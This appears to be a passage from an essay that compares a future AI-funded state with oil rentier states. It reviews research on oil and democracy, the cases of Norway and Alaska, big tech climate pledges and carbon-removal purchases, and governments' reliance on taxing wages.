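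Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that such comparisons between countries could mislead. A country with a weak state might fail to develop other industries, which would leave it reliant on oil, and might also be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. They therefore tracked each country over time, using data from as far back as 1800. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic as its reliance on oil grows.

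They found no such pattern. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, greater resource wealth went with less democracy in only eight and with more democracy in 19. The other 26 showed no clear relationship. Some of their statistical tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. One was that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country tests had no control group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more, so oil may still have held democracy back.

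Their other objection was that most of Haber and Menaldo's data came from a time when few governments had much oil money to spend. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies also kept most of the profits. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets, most often between 1973 and 1976. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

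The table shows the yearly chance that a country became democratic. Oil producers are countries with at least $100 of oil income per person, in 2007 dollars.

| Period | Countries without much oil | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the yearly rates for 1981 to 2002, a country without much oil would have a 56% chance of becoming democratic within those 22 years, compared with 29% for an oil producer. Countries with more than $500 of oil income per person had a yearly chance of 0.74%, or about 15% over the same period.

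Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove the nationalisations caused the change, because the records of when each government took control are too unreliable. The estimated effect also depends on the year chosen as the turning point. In one of their models, a large rise in oil income lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point on a 100-point scale if the turning point is 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is 1984.

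Researchers still dispute whether oil income hinders democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and civil rights. Smith and Waldner argue that any curse is mostly limited to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil helped some very small monarchies there survive as separate states, so they appear in the data, while similar places without oil were absorbed into larger countries and don't appear. Once Smith and Waldner correct for this, they no longer find a curse. They also point out that Latin America's oil producers became democratic, and that Mexico and Indonesia did so after long dictatorships, though both had a lot of oil.

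For step 3, the type of government that receives the money matters as much as the average effect. Andersen and Ross note that in other studies, oil income keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. The leading AI companies are mostly in the United States, an established democracy, so the best precedent is fairly reassuring there. It is much less reassuring for China, the other main centre of AI development.

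### Whether the money comes from taxpayers

Rentier state theory is about government revenue, but most studies measured the value of a country's oil production. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2014) tests the theory better, using a new dataset that separates ordinary taxes from other government income, most of which comes from natural resources. The dataset covers about 155 countries, mainly from 1990 to 2010.

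Countries that relied more on other income were less democratic. In Senegal, taxes provided 91% of government revenue on average, and in Nigeria 22%. A country that moved from Senegal's level to Nigeria's would lose about 11 points out of 100 on the democracy scale within a year. Because countries in the model keep about 87% of their previous score from one year to the next, the effect builds up:

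long-run effect = one-year effect / (1 − 0.87)

This gives a fall of about 80 points, roughly the difference between the United States and Kazakhstan. But the long-run figure depends heavily on how much of their previous score countries keep. If they kept 80% instead of 87%, the same one-year effect would add up to only about 55 points.

Taxes had no consistent effect on democracy. In some versions of the analysis, countries with higher taxes were more democratic, and in others they were slightly less so. This fits Waterbury's doubts about taxation, and suggests that oil money does harm more by paying for patronage and repression than by freeing people from tax. Prichard and colleagues found signs that democracy also affects revenue, and one of their main methods cannot separate the two effects. In the published version, *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (2018), they conclude that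 oil does more harm than other minerals because governments are better at turning it into revenue.

AI profits don't clearly belong in either category. A government would probably collect its share through corporate tax, which this dataset counts as ordinary tax, but the money would come from a few companies and hardly at all from the public. According to the theory, governments bargain with the taxpayers they depend on, particularly those who can leave. An AI-funded government would therefore still have to bargain, but with AI companies, and it might be very responsive to them on issues like energy prices and carbon taxes.

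A government that owned the AI systems would be closer to a modern oil state. A country whose AI companies pay little tax is more like an oil state before 1970, when private companies kept most of the oil profits. Oil did not noticeably hold back democracy in those years, but this is only somewhat reassuring, because the foreign oil companies of that time did not have machines that could replace most of the country's workers.

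### Why some rulers share the money

Even among dictatorships, some oil states have treated their people much better than others. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who would rule for decades took power.

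In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand, and the president's small circle kept control of the oil money. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) apply the rentier comparison to AI but wrongly state that most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. This error hides the most useful part of the comparison, that a ruler who does not need taxes may still spend heavily on the public.

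Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers want to stay in power and otherwise keep as much money as they can, so they build hospitals and schools when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people in an AI-dominated economy. A ruler who shares money out of fear can stop when the fear passes, and AI could remove the threat altogether. On this account, step 3 depends on step 4, because the loss of tax revenue alone does not make states stop serving their citizens unless the citizens also lose their leverage.

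### Climate policy, cheap fuel and saving for later

All these studies measure democracy or public services, and a government could provide good hospitals while ignoring the climate. But Hauser and colleagues found that more democratic countries had more sustainable energy policies, so if oil keeps countries undemocratic, it may also make their energy policies worse. This indirect link is less certain than either of the two correlations behind it, because it depends on both, and each is disputed or preliminary.

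Fuel subsidies provide more direct evidence. Iran, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela have sold petrol to their own people far below the world price for decades. The low prices encourage people to burn more, and the subsidies use up money that could have gone into public transport or clean power. At first, these governments seem to neglect the future in the way the scenario predicts.

Yet these states keep fuel cheap largely because they worry about how citizens would react to higher prices. When Nigeria's government removed its petrol subsidy in January 2012, a national strike forced it to restore part of the subsidy within weeks, and the subsidy lasted until 2023. Iran raised petrol prices in November 2019, and security forces killed hundreds of people in the protests that followed. A government that no longer feared its people could abolish such subsidies easily, which would help the climate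 even as step 3 came true.

Governments can share resource income in less harmful ways than by keeping energy cheap. In 2010, Iran raised energy prices and paid households cash to compensate. People could spend the cash on anything, and the higher prices gave them a reason to use less fuel. An AI-funded state that gave its people an allowance instead of cheap electricity would also avoid encouraging overuse.

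Unlike an AI-funded state, an oil state also has a reason to resist climate policy, because it sells a fuel that causes warming. Saudi Arabia has promised net zero emissions at home by 2060 but has opposed calls in United Nations talks to phase out fossil fuels. A state funded by AI profits would want plenty of cheap power but would care little whether it came from coal or the sun. AI-funded states would therefore probably do better on climate than the record of oil states suggests.

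Countries that depend on minerals other than fuel make a fairer comparison. Chile's non-fuel mineral exports were worth about 13% of national income in 1995. The country has taxed carbon since 2017, starting at $5 a tonne. One country with a low tax is weak evidence, but it shows that a government with a large resource income can adopt a climate policy that oil states resist.

Many oil states plan for the distant future when their own income is at stake. Most have funds that save money in good years and spend it in bad ones, according to Andersen and Ross. Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries, which Drago and Laine attribute to the prospect of declining oil production. Climate change is harder to address because each state can free ride on the efforts of others, but states that live on taxes have this problem just as much.

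### Norway and Alaska

Norway is the clearest counterexample to the idea that resource income makes a state neglect its people. Drago and Laine report that about 30% of its government revenue comes from oil, and that its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in April 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. The fund invests the money abroad so that later generations can share it.

Norway is also a reason to rely less on the warning sign that Drago and Laine propose, a government budget that comes to look like an oil state's. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, almost the same share as Norway gets from oil, but most of its people live in extreme poverty. Knowing how much of a government's revenue comes from resources is therefore not enough to predict which of the two a country will resemble.

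Norway's climate record is unusually good in some respects. It has taxed carbon since 1991, including emissions from its offshore oil and gas industry, and about nine in ten new cars sold there in 2024 were fully electric. Since 2008 it has given Brazil more than $1 billion to reduce deforestation in the Amazon. Much of the benefit goes to people outside Norway, so here a resource-rich state is paying for a global public good. But Norway keeps looking for new oil and gas, and the fuel it exports causes far more emissions than the country produces at home.

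Norway's institutions deserve much of the credit. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, decades before it discovered oil, with little corruption, a capable civil service and an active press. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is therefore a good precedent for rich democracies that come to depend on AI, as long as their institutions survive the transition. But Norwegians kept their jobs and their ability to strike after Norway discovered oil, and people in an economy run by AI might not.

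Alaska saved part of its oil money too, but it has done less about the climate. It had been a state for nine years, with a constitution and elections, when companies found the huge Prudhoe Bay oil field in 1968. In 1976, voters approved a permanent fund that receives at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals. The constitution prevents politicians from spending the fund's principal. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982.

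The dividend gives almost every Alaskan a personal reason to watch how the state handles its money. This has helped protect the fund, but it has also made the size of next year's payment a central issue in state politics. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend by about half to save money. His successor, Mike Dunleavy, campaigned on larger payments. In 2019 Dunleavy disbanded the team Walker had set up to plan for climate change in Alaska, which is warming faster than any other state.

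Alaska's experience is relevant to step 4 because people in the scenario would live on a similar state allowance. Voters who depend on a dividend might resist a climate programme that reduced it, even if they wanted a stable climate. People in the scenario would have a stronger reason to resist than Alaskans, most of whom also earn wages.

### How AI income would differ from oil income

Oil states still depend on engineers, clerks and soldiers, whom an AI-funded state might not need. None of the countries in the statistical studies had automated police or armies, so the studies probably understate how much a very large AI income could help a dictator.

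Oil income also rises and falls with prices that no single exporter controls. Ross cites a study of Jordan, which relied partly on foreign aid and on money sent home by workers abroad. When that income fell in the 1980s, public pressure for political representation grew. A long fall in income can thus give people back some of their influence. Drago and Laine argue that AI, unlike oil, will not run out, so a government that relied on it might never face such a fall. This matters for step 5 because dependence on AI might not be reversible, even though dependence on oil often has been.

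A larger income could also have the opposite effect. In 2008, Angola's government received income worth 43% of the country's output from sources other than ordinary taxes, near the top of the range for oil states. AI profits could exceed that share in an economy many times larger. Even a selfish government could then keep its people comfortable and limit climate change for a small fraction of its budget. Oman's rulers had to give up a substantial part of their income to build a health service, but an AI-funded ruler would have to give up a much smaller part, and might do so for prestige or out of mild concern.

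AI depends much more than oil does on equipment from abroad. A government that seized an oil field in the 1970s could pump from it for decades with fairly ordinary machinery, but one that seized a data centre would soon need new chips. The most advanced chips come mainly from TSMC in Taiwan, which makes them with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Foreign suppliers could therefore put pressure on an AI-funded state, for example by making sales conditional on a carbon price, much as Nordhaus's climate club would use tariffs. Foreign companies and governments would hold this leverage, and ordinary people would benefit only if those governments still answered to their voters. The leverage would also shrink as AI and robots made it easier for a country to build the whole supply chain at home.

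## Observation: what AI companies do about climate change now

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are the closest equivalent today to the scenario's AI owners. They have about two-thirds of the data-centre power capacity of the top fifteen companies tracked by the financial firm Jefferies, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals*. Their conduct is a rough test of step 2, the claim that owners will not pay to slow climate change. They have paid for a good deal of climate protection, more than their own losses from warming could justify. But their emissions are rising quickly, and Microsoft cut its purchases of carbon removal by about 80% in the first half of 2026.

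### Pledges and emissions

Google, Amazon and Meta have promised to reach net zero, which means cutting emissions and removing enough carbon dioxide from the air to balance the rest. Microsoft has promised to become "carbon negative" by removing more than it emits. It also aims to remove, by 2050, as much carbon as it has emitted directly and through its electricity use since its founding in 1975.

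| Company | Main pledge | Latest yearly emissions, million tonnes | Change in one year | Change over a longer period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Carbon negative by 2030 | 20.3 | +25% | +58% since 2020 |
| Google | Net zero by 2030 | 18.8 | +18% | +81% since 2019 |
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | 80.9 | +16% | +58% since 2019 |
| Meta | Net zero in 2030, under review | 11.9 | +45% | More than +105% since 2021 (supply chain only) |

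Microsoft's figures come from its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* and cover the year to June 2025. The other figures are for calendar 2025. Amazon's published total includes its warehouses and delivery network, so only part of it relates to AI. The figure for Amazon's rise since 2019 comes from Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge*. Google's total is the sum of the figures for its parent company, Alphabet, in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*. The percentages for Google come from the trade news site ESG Dive and use a narrower measure that leaves out some purchases the company considers peripheral.

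Together the four companies emit about 130 million tonnes a year, roughly a third of one per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. So reaching net zero would do little for the climate directly. The pledges matter here mainly as evidence of whether owners will pay for something that mostly benefits other people.

Meta is the first of the four to question its own deadline in public. Clancy (2026), in *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset*, reports that two executives opened the company's November 2026 sustainability report by saying that Meta was "re-evaluating our timelines, sequencing and interim milestones", including the 2030 date. They explained that AI had grown faster than Meta expected when it set its goals, that new clean power plants were waiting years for permits and grid connections, and that low-carbon building materials were still scarce. They did not say when Meta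 would decide. *Connecting to a better reality*, Meta's public list of goals, still includes net zero in 2030, along with a promise to have supply-chain emissions at or below their 2021 level by the end of 2031. Those emissions have more than doubled since 2021, so Meta would have to cut them by more than half in five years while it continued to build data centres.

The other three companies are keeping their target dates but sound less confident. Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, Melanie Nakagawa, declined to tell Axios directly that the company was on track for 2030. Her counterpart at Google, Kate Brandt, wrote that reaching the company's goals "is getting harder" (Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*). Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, expects emissions to keep rising for years, according to McDonnell (2026), in *Amazon’s rising carbon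 footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says*. A company can leave a pledge in place without spending anything until the deadline, so the three remaining pledges are weak evidence that the companies will pay.

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI do not appear to have published full accounts of their emissions or dates for reaching net zero. Anthropic has joined Google, Salesforce and others in pledging nearly $1 billion for future carbon removal credits (Hale, *Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others pledge nearly $1 billion*, June 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing from Amazon, so some of the emissions from their models already appear in other companies' totals. SpaceXAI runs its own data centres, and those in Memphis have relied partly on gas turbines since 2024, when the business was called xAI. A new AI company has some reason to make no climate pledges, because it then avoids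 headlines like those about Meta's review.

### How companies count emissions from electricity

Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatt-hours of electricity from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The location-based method attributes 40 tonnes to the data centre. The market-based method allows its owner to report zero after buying 100 certificates, each representing one megawatt-hour from a wind or solar plant.

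If the certificates come from an old wind farm that would have run anyway, buying them removes the 40 tonnes from the company's accounts without reducing emissions. A long-term contract that persuades a bank to finance a new wind farm does reduce emissions, but the two purchases can look the same in a market-based total.

In February 2025, Microsoft stopped buying short-term certificates from existing plants so it could put the money into new ones. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) reports that its market-based emissions from purchased electricity rose from 259,090 tonnes to 2,707,428 tonnes, an increase of 945%. Over the same year, its electricity use grew by 24% and its location-based emissions, which measure the pollution from generating that electricity, grew by 21%. Most of the remaining increase in market-based emissions came from the change in what Microsoft bought.

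That change also explains much of the 25% rise in Microsoft's total emissions. If market-based emissions from electricity had stayed flat, the total would have risen by about 10%. Microsoft chose to report higher emissions in order to finance new plants. If those plants get built, they will help the climate more than the certificates did. A company that cared only about its image would probably have kept the certificates.

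Microsoft's long-term renewable energy contracts and similar sources covered 34.5 of the 37 million megawatt-hours of electricity it used, or about 93%. Its claim to have matched all its electricity with renewable energy also counts the renewable share of ordinary grid power.

The choice of method matters even more for Google, whose emissions from purchased electricity were 2.8 million tonnes by the market-based method and 15.1 million by the location-based method. By the location-based method, total emissions would be about 31 million tonnes for Google, about 30 million for Microsoft and 21.7 million for Meta. This method doesn't credit the companies for the new plants they have financed, so a fair total would lie between the market-based and location-based totals.

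Yearly matching also ignores when and where electricity is generated, although a solar farm in one region cannot run a data centre in another region at night. Google matched 100% of its electricity use with renewable purchases over the year, but only about 65% of its electricity was carbon-free by its stricter measure, which compares supply and use hour by hour. It has begun to use hourly certificates, but these are still scarce.

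### Microsoft and the market for carbon removal

A carbon removal credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has taken out of the air and stored. Some projects plant forests, and others spread crushed rock on fields or capture the carbon dioxide from burning wood waste. Microsoft usually signs contracts of 10 to 15 years with engineered projects and more than 20 years with forest projects. The developers can then borrow money to build, because lenders trust Microsoft to pay.

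In its 2025 fiscal year, Microsoft signed contracts for a record 45 million tonnes of carbon removal, twice as much as the year before and nine times as much as two years before. It made about 90% of all purchases in 2025, according to the tracking firm CDR.fyi, cited in ESG Today's *Microsoft Pauses Carbon Removal Purchases* (2026). The next largest buyer, a coalition called Frontier, had bought about 1.8 million tonnes in total. BloombergNEF, a research firm, put Microsoft's share at 96%, the Miami Herald reported.

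The carbon removal market had its best first quarter ever in 2026, largely because of one huge Microsoft purchase (Biochar Today's *CDR.fyi and Microsoft demonstrate biochar dominance* (2026)). In early April, Microsoft employees began phoning developers to say that purchases were on hold. In one case they cited financial considerations, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026). At least three developers learned that Microsoft was shelving contracts still under negotiation, and another heard that it should check its existing contract in case Microsoft tried to end it (Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026)).

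Nakagawa replied within days that the programme "has not ended". In the full statement, quoted in ESG Today's *Microsoft Says Its Carbon Removal Program “Has Not Ended”*, Nakagawa added that Microsoft might adjust the pace or volume of its purchases but said this would not be "a change in ambition".

Purchases continued, but at a much lower rate. In May Microsoft agreed to buy 650,000 tonnes of carbon removal from BioCirc. In June it bought about 37,000 tonnes from Alt Carbon in India, its first deal in Asia for a removal technology (Servan, 2026, *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat*). By mid-July its purchases for the year had reached 8.55 million tonnes, about 80% less than in the same period of 2025, according to BloombergNEF figures in *Microsoft Cuts Carbon Removal Buying by 80%* (2026). In August it agreed to work with the Norwegian engineering firm Aker Solutions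 to get removal projects ready for financing, but this agreement was not a purchase (Aker Solutions, 2026).

Changemakr Asia's *The math behind Microsoft’s plan to pause carbon removal purchases* raises the possibility that Microsoft already has enough credits to meet its goal, but the quantities make this doubtful. Microsoft's contracts from the last three fiscal years total about 72 million tonnes. Spread evenly over fifteen years, they would deliver less than 5 million tonnes a year, and some run for longer. Microsoft now emits 20 million tonnes a year. Even if it cut its emissions to half their 2020 level, as it originally planned, it would have to remove more than 6 million tonnes in 2030. Its credits would be enough only if much of the removal happens by 2030 or it can save up credits from earlier years.

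The episode shows the weakness of relying on Olson's single large payer, who provides most of a shared good while everyone else contributes little. Suppose Microsoft buys 90 of every 100 tonnes and then cuts its purchases by 80%. The market shrinks to 28 tonnes, and the other buyers would have to buy about eight times as much as before to fill the gap. If ten companies each bought 10 tonnes instead, an 80% cut by one of them would shrink the market by only 8%.

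Other buyers have responded to some extent, as the theory of voluntary giving predicts they will when the largest contributor cuts back. The pledge that Anthropic joined came two months after the pause. In September Google announced its largest removal deal so far, combining crushed rock with methane cuts on rice farms in Brazil, according to BusinessGreen's *Google inks its 'largest ever' carbon and methane removal deal* (2026). These buyers may have planned their purchases long before April, and they started from a low base. Google, for example, had contracted for only 1.38 million tonnes of carbon dioxide removal by the end of 2025.

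The market has survived the pause. Microsoft's existing contracts should still pay developers billions of dollars over several years. Rink (2026), in *Durable CDR Market Update*, calculates that buyers other than Microsoft and Frontier account for 17% of the tonnes under contract but 90% of those delivered so far, because most of the removal that the two large buyers ordered has yet to happen. Giana Amador, who leads an industry group, argues in Axios' *Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow* that supply is the bigger problem, since most projects remove only thousands of tonnes a year. In the longer term, the industry hopes that governments will create steadier demand than a single private buyer can. If step 3 came true and states lost their reason to serve citizens, governments might never create that demand.

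### Clean power, and gas when it is quicker

The companies have been much steadier buyers of clean power. By January 2026 Amazon had invested in projects totaling 42 gigawatts of capacity. Google signed contracts for more than 12 gigawatts in 2025 alone. Brandt estimates that this would supply a country the size of Greece once the plants are running. Microsoft has contracted for 34 gigawatts, though about half of that is still being planned, according to S&P Global (2026).

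They have also backed technologies that few other customers will pay for yet. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and from a fusion plant that Helion Energy is building in Washington state. Google is helping to restart a nuclear plant in Iowa and has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from a planned fusion plant (Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* (2026)). Meta has signed a contract for up to 150 megawatts of geothermal power in New Mexico, and in January 2026 it announced further support for existing and new nuclear plants.

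If early orders make these technologies cheaper, everybody will benefit, including people who paid nothing. But the companies need enormous amounts of electricity whatever they think about the climate, so the contracts are partly self-interested. They fit better with the hope that owners will cut emissions simply because clean power suits them.

When clean power is slow to arrive, the companies also use gas. Microsoft is developing at least two gas-powered data centres, in Texas and West Virginia. Nakagawa told Axios that the company has to weigh its climate goals against reliability and the need to get power quickly. Google has not ruled out gas for new sites. In Louisiana, a utility plans three gas turbines where Meta is building a $27 billion data centre, and in Nebraska, Meta's demand for power has delayed the closure of a coal plant, according to PRI's *Report or address data center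 climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

An owner who cares about the climate might still choose gas. Suppose a $27 billion data centre would earn 15% a year and its gas turbines would emit 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Opening a year late to wait for clean power would cost about $4 billion, or $800 per tonne avoided. The owner could do better by opening on time and paying $100 or $200 a tonne to remove the carbon dioxide. Microsoft says it is exploring ways to deal with the emissions from its gas plants, but it has sharply cut its purchases of carbon removal in the same year.

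### What the owners give away

Some of the richest owners also spend their own money on the climate. In 2020 Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, promised $10 billion for climate and nature and set up the Bezos Earth Fund to spend it by 2030. That was one of the largest climate gifts ever, although it was less than 5% of his 2025 fortune of more than $200 billion. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, paid for a $100 million carbon removal prize, whose winners were announced in 2025.

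The direction has changed since then. By early 2025 the Bezos Earth Fund had stopped supporting the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate goals. In March Breakthrough Energy, a clean technology organisation founded by Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates in 2015, cut its policy teams in the United States and Europe. In October Gates argued in an essay that climate change was serious but would not end civilisation, and that donors should give more weight to health and farming in poor countries.

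Gates's argument complicates step 2 because it doesn't depend on owners being selfish. A generous owner might reasonably decide that a dollar saves more lives through vaccines than through carbon removal. If most generous owners agreed, they would give away a lot of money without spending it on the climate.

Philanthropy is also far too small to replace public spending. The programme in the opening story would cost 2% of world income, which is now more than $2 trillion a year. That is over 200 times the total Bezos promised for a decade.

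### Climate spending beside AI spending

Microsoft spent $41 billion on AI infrastructure between April and June 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Microsoft investit davantage dans une IA polluante* (Loupia, 2026). Its Climate Innovation Fund, which invests in cleaner fuels, materials and power, has allocated $815 million since 2020, about as much as Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure every two days that quarter. In 2025, companies worldwide signed contracts for future carbon credits worth about $12 billion, which they will pay over many years. That total is less than a third of what Microsoft spent on AI in those three months.

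A full comparison is impossible because the companies do not publish what they pay for carbon removal and a power contract is only partly climate spending. If a company pays $50 for a megawatt-hour of solar power when gas power would have cost $45, it has spent $5 on the climate, or nothing if the solar power is cheaper than gas.

By a rough calculation, Microsoft could afford much more carbon removal. Removing all 20.3 million tonnes of its latest yearly emissions would cost about $2 billion at $100 a tonne, or $6 billion at $300. That is between 1% and 4% of its yearly AI budget at the rate of spending in spring 2026. No supplier could deliver that much removal today, but new suppliers get built through long-term contracts, and Microsoft is signing fewer of them. Lack of money does not explain its behaviour, which fits the idea that competition makes owners reluctant to divert money from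 AI.

### Why the companies pay at all

Microsoft's own losses from climate change cannot explain its purchases of carbon removal. Under Nordhaus's rule, a self-interested payer would spend no more per tonne than its share of world output times the social cost of carbon. Microsoft's revenue of $282 billion is about 0.25% of world output, and this overstates its share because revenue includes money passed on to suppliers. At the high social cost of $1,367 a tonne that Bilal and Känzig use, Microsoft would pay at most about $3.40 a tonne, while carbon removal costs from tens of dollars a tonne for forests to hundreds for machines.

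The company therefore has other reasons to pay. Its leaders may believe in the cause, some of its customers ask about emissions, and it competes for employees who care about them. Amazon, for example, faced pressure from its staff. In September 2019, Bezos announced the company's net-zero pledge one day before thousands of technology workers, including many from Amazon, walked out to demand action on climate change. Amazon dates its first internal discussion of net-zero goals to 2015, so the walkout may have only sped up the pledge.

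Politicians and local residents apply pressure too. In a letter published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, lawmakers warned Meta that two of its data-centre projects would produce air pollution and millions of tonnes of greenhouse gases each year. Local voters have turned against data centres.

Shareholders have pushed much less. A proposal that Meta disclose a plan to match its growing energy demand with new renewable power or equal cuts in emissions won 3.25% of the vote, according to PRI, the United Nations-backed investor network. Mark Zuckerberg controls roughly 60% of Meta's votes, so if he opposed the plan, support among the other shareholders was about 8%. Even that is very low, which supports Tallarita's doubts that investors will make companies protect the climate.

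Most of this outside pressure comes from people whom an AI-dominated economy would no longer need as workers or customers. An automated Amazon would have no staff to walk out, and a company that sold mainly to other machine-run firms would have few customers who cared about its emissions. Future owners may therefore pay less than companies' current behavior suggests, unless their own convictions or their losses from warming replaced that pressure.

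The present may also be unusually bad for emissions, because the companies are building so fast. Buildings, servers and other equipment account for about 43% of Microsoft's emissions, and this part grew by 44% in a year. It would fall if construction slowed, even if Microsoft did nothing more for the climate. The companies could also find their pledges easier to keep once the nuclear and geothermal plants they have ordered start running. But in an economy that grew by 20% a year, construction would keep accelerating, and emissions from steel, concrete and chips would fall only if their makers switched to cleaner methods faster than demand grew.

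## Observation: what taxpayers and voters still pay for and decide

Rich countries still raise more than two-fifths of their tax revenue from people's work, and voters can still block a data centre they dislike. The present is therefore far from steps 1, 3 and 4, in which people lose their wages, their state's attention and their leverage. But even governments that depend on workers and answer to voters have left most of the cost of dealing with climate change unpaid for decades, so this neglect began before AI, though AI could make it worse.

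### Who pays for climate protection now

The world put about $2 trillion into climate protection in 2024, according to *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, a yearly count by the research group Climate Policy Initiative (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026).

| Source of the money | Billion dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government budgets | 140 | 7% |
| Development banks, state-owned banks and climate funds | 455 | 23% |
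| State-owned companies | 157 | 8% |
| Private banks and other commercial lenders | 572 | 28% |
| Private companies | 327 | 16% |
| Households | 333 | 17% |
| Other | 24 | 1% |

Public bodies, including state-owned banks and companies, provide 38% of the total. China accounts for 72% of the money from those banks and companies.

The total is close to 2% of world output, the cost of the programme in the opening story, but most of it is not a sacrifice. A bank that lends money for a wind farm gets it back with interest from electricity customers. The count also includes the full price of an electric car, although the buyer might have spent nearly as much on a petrol one. Grants, which nobody has to repay, came to $134 billion, or about 0.12% of world output. That understates what people give up, because they also pay through tax credits and higher energy bills. Even so, the true figure is probably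 far below $2 trillion.

Private money goes to climate protection that earns a return. Energy, transport and buildings receive nearly 95% of the money for cutting emissions, while heavy industry, farming and waste get very little. Preparing for climate damage, for example by building flood defences, received only $64 billion. This fits step 2, the claim that owners will not pay for protection that costs them more than they gain.

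It also shows how the problem can shrink. The cost of solar power fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, and most new large renewable plants are now cheaper than new fossil fuel plants. Abraham and colleagues credit much of this to early government support. Taxpayers and electricity customers paid for solar while it lost money, and cleaner cement and carbon removal still need someone to pay for them in the same way.

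Spending is growing too slowly to close the gap. It rose by 30% in 2021, by 6% in 2024 and by an estimated 2.5% in 2025. Limiting warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century would take an average of $7.8 trillion a year between 2025 and 2030, about four times what the world now spends on cutting emissions.

### How much states still depend on workers

Personal income tax provided 23.7% of tax revenue in the average OECD country in 2023, and social security contributions another 25.5%, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). Some of the income tax falls on pensions, investments and the self-employed. In the 29 countries that the OECD (2025) examined in a separate chapter, wages accounted for about 70% of it. Applying that share to the average country, and adding small payroll taxes, gives

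0.70 × 23.7% + 25.5% + 1.5% ≈ 43.5%

Corporate tax brought in 11.9%, barely more than in 2022, so Drago and Laine's warning sign has not yet appeared. But wages provided a smaller share of income tax in 2023 than in 2011 in 19 of the 29 countries, and investment income provided a larger share in most of them. Even so, income tax on wages grew faster than the economy in 18. Poorer countries depend less on taxing wages directly. According to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*, low- and middle-income countries raise more than half their revenue from taxes on goods and services, though people pay many of those taxes out of their wages.

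Evidence for step 1 is beginning to appear in the labour share. The official measure for American businesses fell to about 54% in 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947, but it had been falling since about 2000, long before companies could have replaced many people with today's AI. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* that the labour share has fallen by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year across many countries. Employees in the European Union now receive 51.9% of the value that the economy produces. At the historical pace, that share would take 130 to 260 years to halve.

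Studies of AI's effect on jobs have reached different results. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations using American payroll records. They found that after late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the jobs most exposed to AI relative to less exposed jobs, while experienced workers kept their positions. This resembles the first stage of Drago and Laine's pyramid replacement. (Irwin, Wu and Barez describe the result as a 16% rise in unemployment, but the study did not measure unemployment.) In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on pay or hours in exposed occupations through 2024. Both studies mostly cover AI systems weaker than the ones companies use now. In September 2026, the OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* still called AI's effects on employment and wages uncertain.

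### What a government would lose if the labour share halved

European Union governments take 37.0% of labour income and 19.6% of capital income, according to figures that Bastani and colleagues collected. The table shows roughly what these taxes would raise if the labour share halved from 51.9% to about 26% and both rates stayed the same. The amounts are percentages of value added, a measure of output slightly smaller than GDP.

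| Tax on | Now | With half the labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Labour income | 19.2 | 9.6 |
| Capital income | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| Total | 28.6 | 24.1 |

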